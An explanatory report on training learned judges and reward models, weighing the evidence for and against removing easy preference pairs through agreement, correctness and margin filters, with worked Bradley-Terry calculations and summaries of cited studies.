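# What happens to a learned judge when easy cases are removed from its training data

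## How learned judges are trained and what makes a case easy

A learned judge is a machine-learning model trained to score or compare answers, usually ones written by another AI model. Developers use learned judges to steer the training of language models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to run evaluations too large for human readers. Judges learn from examples labelled by people or other models. In many examples the right verdict is obvious, as when one answer is correct and the other is nonsense, or when every annotator chose the same answer. Many training pipelines discard these easy cases because the judge seems to learn nothing from them. Some practitioners instead train mainly on easy cases, and others leave the mix unchanged. Comparing these policies requires knowing how a judge turns labels into scores and what makes a case "easy", a word that has at least three meanings in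 practice.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Learned judges are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. A reward model is a learned judge that gives an answer a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard way to build one. Engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a score for a prompt and answer together, then train it to score the preferred answer in each pair higher than the rejected one. The finished reward model can then be used to train another language model to produce higher-scoring answers, or it can rank several candidate answers so that a system returns the best.

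The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of answers A and B. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between them, the reward gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding five points to every score would not change any probability.

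Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. A pair with a score gap of 1 in favour of the labelled winner has a loss of 0.31, a gap of 2.2 in the same direction has a loss of 0.11, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction has a loss of 1.31. Pairs that the model already separates widely and correctly add little to the total, which is the main reason they seem dispensable.

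When several annotators compare the same two answers, developers usually take the majority vote as the label, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of disagreement in preference data. A pair on which five annotators split three to two then gets the same label as a pair on which all five agreed. If each vote instead enters the training data separately, and nine in ten annotators prefer A, the loss on that pair is lowest at a score gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability that A is preferred.

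### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge in words. The simplest version requires no training for the job. A prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers, explain itself briefly and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Developers who want a better judge train one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method. The model receives a prompt and two answers, without the label, and writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of reasoning that ended in matching verdicts more likely.

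This reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a matching verdict earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%. Other training schemes reward accurate probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned language models to match the distribution of preferences over a pair, using ten annotations for each of 5,000 prompts in one arm and one annotation for each of 50,000 prompts in the other.

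### Accuracy and calibration

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on about nine in ten of the verdicts to which it assigns 90% confidence. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, calculates it for preference probabilities by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the absolute difference between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

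Suppose a judge compares ten pairs. It assigns 90% probability to its choice in five pairs and 60% in the other five, and three of the five choices in each group match the label. Accuracy is therefore 60% in each group and overall. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first group and equals it in the second. Each group holds half the cases, so the expected calibration error is half of 30 plus half of 0, or 15 points.

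If the same judge gives the same ten verdicts with 60% confidence in each, its accuracy is still 60% and its calibration error is zero. A reward model's confidence can easily change without affecting its accuracy, because halving every reward gap changes every probability but no verdicts. A training set can therefore worsen a judge's calibration without changing how it ranks answers, and an experiment that reports only accuracy will miss this.

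On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% for a general language model with no training as a judge and 5.2% for its best trained judge, after grouping the scores into three tiers of quality. The trained judge was also more accurate, at 91% compared with 70%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a later test set, and found that the well-calibrated ones were mostly accurate too, but the correlation was loose enough for a model to do well on one measure and badly on the other.

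Both measures also depend on the set of cases used to compute them. A judge that reports 90% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated on a set where it is right nine times in ten, but overconfident by 30 percentage points on a harder set where it is right six times in ten.

### Three kinds of filter

An *agreement filter* keeps or drops examples according to how much annotators agree. Suppose five people compare two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney, and all five choose Canberra. A filter that removes unanimous pairs would drop this one. Other filters remove examples with high disagreement, as was done for the original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with at least three annotators for each pair.

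A *correctness filter* drops examples where a reference model's judgment already matches the label. Zhang and colleagues give a pair that shows how this differs from agreement among annotators. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, and the annotators disagreed about which was better. If three of four preferred the long answer, and the reference model, like many, scores long answers highly, its judgment matches the majority label and the filter drops the pair as easy, even though the annotators were divided.

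A *margin filter* keeps or drops pairs according to the difference between the two answers' scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models, by this difference. One pair near the top answers the question "How many chloroplasts do hyenas have?" One answer explains that animals have none and scores 10, while the other gives a figure of around 100 and scores 2. A filter that removes gaps of more than five points would drop this pair. Pairs with no gap are at the bottom, such as two rewrites of one sentence that differ only in "into" and "to". About half the pairs in the dataset differ by less than one point, so the threshold determines how much data remains.

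Margin filters can remove either the pairs with close scores or the pairs with scores far apart. Pang and colleagues say that preference training commonly discards close pairs as probable noise. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set, instead excludes pairs more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale to keep the test hard. The source of the scores also matters, because human ratings, a language model's ratings and an earlier judge's reward gaps can rank the same pairs differently.

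### How far the filters coincide

All three filters would probably drop the Canberra pair. If most easy cases were like it, the choice of filter would hardly matter, and the results of an experiment on one kind would apply to the others. The best evidence on how closely agreement and model correctness are related comes from a related field. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied an automatic filter called AFLite to two collections of language-inference problems, MNLI and SNLI. The task in both is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

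AFLite is a correctness filter that works in rounds. In each round, it trains many weak classifiers on random portions of the remaining data, using a language model's internal representations of the examples, and removes the examples whose labels at least 75% of the classifiers predict. Phang and colleagues ran it with representations from 18 language models, and with most of them the first round alone removed more than half of the examples. Five people had labelled each example, and the dataset included only those on which at least three agreed, so the researchers could check how often annotators had agreed on the removed and the surviving examples.

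| Annotator agreement | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Removed in the first round (range over 18 models) | 90.4–91.0% | 89.6–89.9% |
| Kept, weakest filtering model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Kept, strongest filtering model | 73.2% | 73.2% |

The filter therefore tends to keep examples whose labels agree less, and does so more strongly as the model behind it improves. The examples that survive the strongest filter average fewer than four matching labels out of five, where the minimum is three. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

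More surprisingly, between a quarter and a half of the examples that AFLite removed as easy had at least one dissenting label. Agreement on the removed examples was about 90.6%, which means an average of 0.47 dissenting labels per example, and no example can have more than two. An agreement filter that removed only unanimous examples would have kept every example with a dissenting label.

The models in that study are old, and its task is not preference judgment. A newer study of text classification finds the same partial overlap with current models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three human coders and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label texts from 14 political science studies with yes or no. They held out one coder at a time and measured how often the models matched that coder's label. In the seven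 studies with more reliable coding, the models matched it on about 89% of the texts where the other two coders agreed and 66% of those where they split. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. A filter that discarded texts the models already labeled correctly, with the held-out coder's label as the answer key, would remove about two-thirds of the disputed texts and keep between a tenth and a fifth of the agreed ones.

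For learned judges, the overlap between annotator agreement and reward gap looks even weaker. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind HelpSteer2 and a second preference dataset, MultiPref, and found that annotators diverged on 24% and 39% of the pairs, respectively. They then tested whether a small reward gap identifies the pairs on which annotators diverged sharply, using a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help. A prompted language-model judge did little better. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73% of the high-agreement pairs and 74% of the disputed ones. A margin filter that uses scores from such a judge is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement filter.

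Margins that come from people track agreement somewhat better. In HelpSteer3, a successor dataset, annotators also state how strongly they prefer an answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.3 in this dataset between the strength of the other annotators' preference and whether a held-out annotator chose the same answer. This probably understates the link, because the analysis included only cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer. In those cases, the held-out annotator agreed with even the weakest preferences 96% of the time, which left little variation to explain.

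A result about one kind of filter therefore does not carry over to another without an argument.

### The comparison that matters

If a filter keeps 40,000 of 100,000 labelled pairs, a fair comparison is between a judge trained on those 40,000 and a judge trained on 40,000 pairs drawn at random from the full pool. A judge trained on the whole pool would differ in both how much data it had and which data it had. If the filter also removes easy cases from the test set, the result describes only hard cases, but the judge in use will receive whatever its users send it. In this report, *ordinary cases* are examples drawn at random from what the judge receives in use. Many of them are easy by any of the three definitions.

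The question is how accurate and well calibrated a judge trained on filtered data is on ordinary cases, compared with a judge trained on a random sample with the same number of pairs. The answers for accuracy and calibration may differ. Training sets with the same number of pairs do not always require the same labeling effort, because an agreement filter needs several people's votes on every pair in the pool, including the pairs it discards.

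## The case for removing easy cases

One reason to remove easy cases is that the budget is limited. Annotators charge for every label, and every pair takes training time, whether or not the judge learns anything from it. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how much a judge can learn from one label, and this amount falls steeply as the outcome becomes more certain.

### What one label reveals

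Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. The reward gap that matches this split is the logit of $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a judge has to estimate it from a limited number of votes. Statisticians measure how much one vote adds to such an estimate by its Fisher information, which for the reward gap is

$$I_{\text{gap}} = p(1-p)$$

TheQuantity $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when annotators split evenly, 0.09 when 90% of them agree, and 0.0099 when 99% agree. The typical error of the estimate after $n$ votes is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With a hundred votes, the error in the gap is therefore about 0.2 at an even split, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%. Matching the precision of the even split would take about 25 times as many votes at 99%, because large gaps all produce nearly the same votes. A gap of 4 means that 98.2% of annotators prefer A, and a gap of 6 means that 99.8% do,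 so a hundred votes will contain about two dissenters in the first case and probably none in the second.

The $p$ in this formula describes how annotators split, so the calculation most directly supports an agreement filter. It supports a correctness filter only to the extent that the cases a reference model gets right match the cases annotators agree on, and the match is partial.

### Spending the labelling budget on close pairs

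Active learning means choosing which examples to have labelled, usually those the model is least sure of. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) apply it to reward models. They want to order every pair correctly and don't need the exact size of each reward gap. They keep a confidence interval for each gap. If the interval runs from 1 to 5, the gap is poorly known, but the order is settled because every value is positive. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the gap is known quite precisely, but the order is still open. They send annotators the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. The second interval would have to shrink by 0.3, while the first already excludes zero.

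Older methods query the pair with the widest interval, wherever the interval lies. Zhao and Jun compare this rule with the new one on a simple problem with $d$ pairs that have no features in common. All the gaps equal 1 except for one small gap $\varepsilon$. The older rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The new rule stops querying each pair once its order is clear, and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the older rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

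They also tested the rule on real judges, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They froze a small language model, trained only the output layer that produces the score, and collected labels in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other methods. The held-out pairs were drawn at random from the same dataset, so this tests ordinary cases, at least as that dataset represents them. Zhao and Jun did not report results for easy and hard pairs separately or measure calibration on the real data. In a second test, the trained judges picked the best of eight drafts for each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Their rule had the highest average score, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

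This evidence favours close pairs, but the rule that did best still queries an easy pair until its order is clear and keeps those labels for training, whereas a filter would remove them. On the real data, a simpler rule that always queries the pair nearest to a tie lagged at the start but eventually reached similar accuracy.

The simpler near-tie rule did much worse on artificial data. Zhao and Jun built a pool of 60 easy pairs, each with its own mix of features, and 40 hard pairs that differed mainly along one shared direction. The rule used its budget on the hard pairs and gathered little information about the other directions, so the intervals for many easy pairs stayed wide. It could confidently order far fewer pairs than any other method. Zhao and Jun designed the hard pairs to be alike, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with real preferences.

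Active learning also reduces annotation costs, because it picks pairs before anyone has labelled them. A filter that drops labelled pairs saves only training time.

### When every sampled judgment is right

For language models that judge in words, there is a sharper argument. Many developers train such judges with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same case, and GRPO turns their rewards $r_i$ into an advantage for each judgment,

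$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes judgments with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM in this way, with four judgments per case, each rewarded 1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. If three judgments are correct, each of them has an advantage of 0.58 and the incorrect one has −1.73. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The case then affects the model only through a separate penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the computing time spent writing the four judgments is wasted.

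If a judge is right 95% of the time on a case, 81% of its groups of four judgments will be all correct, and a unanimous group gives no training signal. On a case it gets right half the time, only one group in eight is unanimous. A case the judge gets wrong 95% of the time also gives no signal in 81% of groups, so this is as much a reason to drop cases the judge almost always gets wrong as to drop easy ones. The argument is weaker for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, where an easy pair's effect on training shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

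The clearest measurements of this effect come from models that solve problems, not from judges. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had each model attempt every problem in a training set several times and ranked the problems by success rate. They then ran GRPO on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a middle tenth or a random tenth, with the same number of training steps each time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on the hardest tenth raised held-out test accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points across three models, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth. For the smallest model, 34% of training steps on hard problems had mixed results and so produced a training signal, compared with 4% on easy ones.

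The main result is the gap between the hardest and easiest tenths, but a developer deciding whether to filter needs to know how the hardest tenth compares with a random tenth. The hardest tenth's advantage over a random tenth was smaller, at 1 to 5 points on GSM8K. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, it was 4 to 15 points. For a fourth model, which started out much weaker at maths, the hardest and random tenths were one point apart. The held-out problems were not selected for difficulty, so the improvement extends to ordinary maths problems.

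It is uncertain whether this would extend to judges, because a maths problem has a correct answer and a preference pair may not. If a model keeps failing a maths problem, the problem is probably difficult, but if a judge keeps missing the label on a preference pair, the pair may be difficult, the annotators may have disagreed, or the label may be wrong.

### How existing pipelines drop easy cases

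Liu and colleagues removed easy cases from DeepSeek-GRM's training data at two stages. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate judgments written by an existing language model. For each prompt and its set of answers, the existing model wrote three judgments, each time setting out criteria, criticising the answers and scoring each answer from 1 to 10. A judgment counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best. They discarded incorrect judgments, and if all three were correct, they discarded the whole case as "too easy". For the reinforcement-learning stage, they had a smaller model judge each case three times and dropped the cases it judged correctly every time.

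Easy cases could still get past the filter and into the training data during the imitation stage. In that stage, the reference model also judged each case once with the right answer included in its prompt, and Liu and colleagues rejected these judgments only if they were incorrect.

The finished judge averaged 69.9% across several reward-model test sets, and a version trained without any of the sampled judgments from the imitation stage averaged 68.7%. The second version lacked both the easy-case rule and all the data it was applied to, so the comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect. Liu and colleagues did not compare filtered and unfiltered training on ordinary cases. *EQA-RM* (Chen, Tan and Chen, 2025) used the same kind of rule for a judge that scores answers to questions about videos of indoor scenes.

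R3, a family of judges that score answers against a written rubric, comes closer to a test of removing easy cases. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) began with 20,000 examples chosen for variety and had a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, judge each one. They dropped the examples where its verdict differed from the label, which left about 14,000. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then judged each remaining example five times without reasoning first, and they dropped as trivial any example it got right all five times. This second filter removed roughly 70% of the remaining data, leaving about 4,000 examples. These form a middle band of difficulty, because the first filter had already removed cases that were too hard for DeepSeek-R1, along with any that had wrong labels.

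Anugraha and colleagues trained judges on both the 14,000 and the 4,000 examples and reported their scores on RewardBench. Its Chat section has 358 comparisons of conversational answers, and most judges get at least 90% of them right. The comparisons in its Chat Hard section are meant to mislead a judge, and in many of them the worse answer looks attractive. The table gives the percentage correct for the six models whose parameters were all trained.

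| Base model | Chat, 14,000 | Chat, 4,000 | Chat Hard, 14,000 | Chat Hard, 4,000 | Overall, 14,000 | Overall, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4 | 85.9 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.4 | 88.3 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8 | 91.6 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.3 | 92.6 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 92.3 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
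| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 94.5 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |

Supporters of filtering can point out that, with less than a third of the data, five of the six judges lost less than a point overall and all six improved on Chat Hard. But all six got worse on Chat, by 2.8 points on average, and five scored 0.1 to 1.4 points below the same base model with no training as a judge. The pattern was similar on RM-Bench, another test set, which sorts its comparisons by difficulty. All six judges trained on 4,000 examples were less accurate on the easy comparisons, and five were more accurate on the hard ones.

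Anugraha and colleagues did not train a judge on 4,000 examples drawn at random from the 14,000, so the loss on Chat could come from having less data rather than from removing the easy examples. The gain on Chat Hard is harder to explain that way, since less data would not normally help. The pattern also weakened when they used a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. With that method, three of the five models that they trained on both sets did better on Chat with the smaller one.

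Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used hard cases differently in an earlier pipeline, *OffsetBias*. They wanted to correct judges that preferred long or confident answers even when those answers were wrong. They had language models write bad answers in an attractive style and paired them with good ones. They discarded a pair if two existing judges both identified the good answer. Together, this filter and earlier quality checks removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

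Park and colleagues then added these pairs to 268,000 ordinary preference pairs, so the hard cases made up about 3% of the final training set. A language model trained on the mixture matched 77.9% of a set of human preferences about chatbot answers, up from 73.7% with the ordinary pairs alone. This is the closest any of these pipelines comes to a test on ordinary cases, and it supports adding hard cases to a normal mix, but it doesn't test removing the easy ones. When they adapted a reward model with the same hard pairs, its score rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard and fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on Chat. Park and colleagues warn that their pairs could bias judges against the styles they used to favour, and advise against training on these pairs alone.

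### Selection by small reward gap

The best controlled evidence for removing easy cases comes from a margin filter. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept a tenth of each of four preference datasets and compared the resulting reward models with ones trained on a random tenth. They took their scores from a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour preferred answers without building a separate reward model. Such a model still contains a reward implicitly. It is proportional to

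$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(\text{answer})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities of the answer before and after DPO. An answer that DPO made much more likely has a high implicit reward. Qi and colleagues subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's and kept the tenth of pairs with the smallest result. The table shows the overall accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

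| Training data | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and did better on the Chat section every time. This is evidence that such a filter need not reduce accuracy on easy comparisons, and it suggests that at least some of R3's loss on Chat came from the smaller dataset. On reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than random ones on three of the four datasets. The full dataset was still better overall on three of the four. Qi and colleagues write that their selection beat full training in over 67.5% of cases, but in their table of reward-model results it is ahead in 11 of 20 comparisons. They tested on RewardBench, which is a constructed test set,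 and not on a random draw from the datasets themselves.

Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by their signed value, so a gap of −3 comes before a gap of 0. A negative gap means that the DPO model prefers the answer labeled worse. If the model disagrees with the labels on more than a tenth of a dataset, the selected tenth will contain only disagreements, starting with the widest, and will exclude every pair that the model gets narrowly right. The method therefore partly filters by correctness, keeping the DPO model's worst errors. Those errors may contribute as much to the method's success as close pairs do.

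Qi and colleagues justify the choice of small gaps by looking at the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each pair moves the judge's parameters. In a reward model, the size of the gradient from one pair is a product of two factors:

$$(1 - \hat{p}) \times \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability the judge gives the labelled winner, and $\theta$ denotes the judge's parameters. The first factor is 0.5 for a tie and 0.01 for a pair that the judge gets right with 99% confidence. Their argument relies on this factor, which applies to the judge under training, but they measured the gaps with a different model.

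The second factor can reverse the order. If the score comes from a simple output layer on top of a language model, the second factor for that layer is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Suppose the judge gets a pair right with 90% confidence and the two answers lie 10 units apart. The gradient for that pair has size 0.1 × 10 = 1. A near-tie between answers only 1 unit apart has a gradient of size 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The easy pair moves the output layer twice as far, although the judge has much less to learn from it. This representation-distance bias means that widely separated pairs can dominate training even after the judge ranks them correctly.

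That gives supporters of filtering another argument, since removing widely separated pairs would let fine distinctions shape more of the training. But it also conflicts with their usual premise that easy pairs contribute almost nothing. A developer could instead keep all the labels and divide each pair's gradient by the distance between its answers' representations. That distance also differs from the gap between scores, so a margin filter would remove only those widely separated pairs whose scores are also far apart.

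### What close pairs cannot teach

The calculation at the start of this section measured how much a label reveals about the gap in a single pair. A judge also has to score unlabelled answers, so it must learn how much each feature of an answer matters. The pairs that are most informative about this are different from the pairs whose labels reveal the most about their own gaps.

Take a judge that scores answers only by their number of factual errors, with each error costing $w$ points. Two answers that differ by $x$ errors have a reward gap of $wx$. A small change in $w$ moves the gap by $x$ times as much, so one label carries information $x^2 p(1-p)$ about $w$. For a given $w$, $x$ is proportional to the gap, and the gap is the logit of $p$. The information about the weight is therefore proportional to

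$$I_{\text{weight}} = \left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 p(1-p)$$

| Share of annotators who prefer the better answer | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.039 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.307 |
| 92% | 0.074 | 0.439 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.297 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.048 |

At an exact tie, a label gives no information about the weight, because both answers have the same number of errors and the vote cannot depend on how much each error lowers the score. The information per label peaks near 92% agreement, and a label at 98% carries about seven times as much as one at 60%. For example, if each error lowers the score by 0.4 points, one extra error produces roughly a 60% preference and ten extra errors produce a 98% preference. Votes on the ten-error pair show much more clearly how much errors matter.

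Zhao and Jun derive the same expression from the number of labels needed to settle the order of a pair. That number is inversely proportional to the squared logit times $p(1-p)$, so a 60% pair needs about seven times as many labels as a 98% pair. They conclude that annotators should devote most of their time to close pairs, since clear ones take so few labels to settle. That is correct if the goal is to rank a fixed set of pairs, and a judge that chooses among similar drafts may need such fine rankings. But the same figures imply that the few labels used on clear pairs are the most valuable for learning the weights.

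Real answers differ in many ways at once, which makes close pairs somewhat more informative. If one answer has fewer errors and the other is better organised, an even split among annotators shows that the two advantages carry about equal weight. A near-tie between very different answers can therefore reveal the relative weights of two features. It reveals nothing about the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight leaves an exact tie unchanged. That size determines how large the judge's reward gaps are, and so how confident it is. A near-tie between two almost identical answers, such as the rewrites that differ only in "into" and "to", reveals little about either the relative weights or their overall size.

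The calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that annotators never make mistakes. In practice, a few careless votes would obscure the difference between 98% and 99.9% agreement, and pairs with such high agreement carry little information anyway. So the argument for removing easy cases is sound for the most extreme ones. But a filter has to estimate $p$ from a handful of votes. When 92% of annotators would prefer one answer, a panel of five will choose it unanimously about two times in three. A filter that drops every unanimous pair would discard most of the pairs at the peak of the table along with the trivial ones.

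## The case for training mainly on clear pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels that reveal most about a feature's weight come from pairs on which about 92% of annotators agree. Supporters of clear pairs go further and argue that hard pairs can make a model worse, so they would keep only the pairs with an obvious winner. Some developers already build datasets this way. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model from December 2025, had weak models write some of the candidate answers and used the worst candidate as the rejected one, according to *From research to practice*, a set of teaching slides from RLHF Book.

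Of the six main studies behind this view, three trained reward models. The other three trained only policies, the models that write answers, so they are indirect evidence about judges.

### Reward models trained on wide gaps

Earlier findings conflict on whether easy or hard pairs make better training data. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the truth, and measuring difficulty by the gap between the two responses' scores. They trained both reward models and policies. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, particularly for small base models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

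This result directly supports training on clear pairs, because it includes judges. But a fifth of a dataset could match the whole either because easy pairs are unusually useful for training or because much of the dataset is redundant. In the second case, a random fifth would do almost as well. In the reward-model experiments by Qi and colleagues, even training on a random tenth of the data came within 1.3 to 6.2 points of the full dataset on RewardBench.

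Qi and colleagues succeeded with the smallest gaps, which seems to contradict the oracle result. Their measure of difficulty may explain part of the conflict. Some of the pairs that their model got badly wrong may have an obvious winner, and an oracle would classify those as easy.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared filtered data with random data of the same size in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and used it to measure the reward gap in every pair. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps, keeping between 40% and 90% of the data. The filter uses only the size of the gap, not its direction, so it also keeps pairs that the first model gets confidently wrong. They tested the new models on ordinary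 cases, using 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset's test portion, 700 about helpfulness and 300 about harmlessness.

For judges built on Llama 2, accuracy on those pairs was similar whether the training data was filtered or random. Filtering raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, which is the average probability that a judge gives to the labelled winner. Despite its name, this number does not measure calibration. A judge that is right on seven pairs in ten and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its calibrated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If it gives the same verdicts with 95% confidence, its calibrated accuracy rises to 68%, although it is overconfident by 25 points. The judges trained on filtered data were more confident than those trained on random data, but they were not right more often. Their calibration would be better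 only if the judges trained on random data were underconfident.

The effect was larger when Lin and colleagues used the judges to train policies by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose a policy's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. The share of training pairs kept for the judge is in brackets.

| Base model | Judge trained on all pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
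|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, which makes both kinds of subset look better, but wide-gap data also beat random data at nearly every other size. Results tended to get worse when the filter kept less than half the pairs. Lin and colleagues think the remaining pairs were so uniform that the judge learned an oversimplified preference.

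### The squared-error argument

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer wide gaps when a dataset records only one winner for each pair. If a share $p$ of annotators would choose answer A, the ideal loss weights A's victory by $p$ and B's by $1-p$. When A is the recorded winner, the usual loss gives A's victory a weight of 1. For a judge that assigns the pair a reward gap $g$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)g$.

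Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset, and write the result as a product:

$$\text{MSE} = \left[\text{Var}(p) + (1 - \text{E}[p])^2\right] \times \text{E}[g^2]$$

The first factor shrinks as average agreement rises and as agreement becomes more uniform across pairs. They conclude that the best training pairs have large and consistent differences.

The weak point is the second factor, which grows with the gaps. Splitting the average into a product assumes that $p$ and $g$ are unrelated, but in the Bradley-Terry model each determines the other. Without the split, the squared error for one pair is $(1-p)^2g^2$, which is zero at an exact tie, peaks at 0.078 near 78% agreement, and falls to 0.006 at 98%. This favours very clear pairs over moderately clear ones, but it gives no reason to drop near-ties, where the loss is the same whichever answer wins.

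The calculation also assumes that the dataset always records the majority's choice. If the label is instead one annotator's vote, the loss is right on average, with random error of variance $g^2p(1-p)$. This is the same expression that measured how much a label reveals about a feature's weight, and it peaks near 92% agreement. So the pairs that add the most noise to the loss are also the most informative about the weight, and a filter that minimises the noise would discard that information.

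### Wrong labels among close pairs

A simpler argument for clear pairs is that their labels are more often right. Suppose a model scores both answers in each pair, and its error in estimating the margin between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It will choose the wrong winner in about 31% of pairs with a true margin of 0.5, but in only about 0.1% of pairs with a true margin of 3. *Less is More* (2025) recommends wide margins for this reason. It attributes part of the harm in DPO to noisy data that shrink the model's parameters, and it combines several estimates of each margin so that any one scorer's errors matter less.

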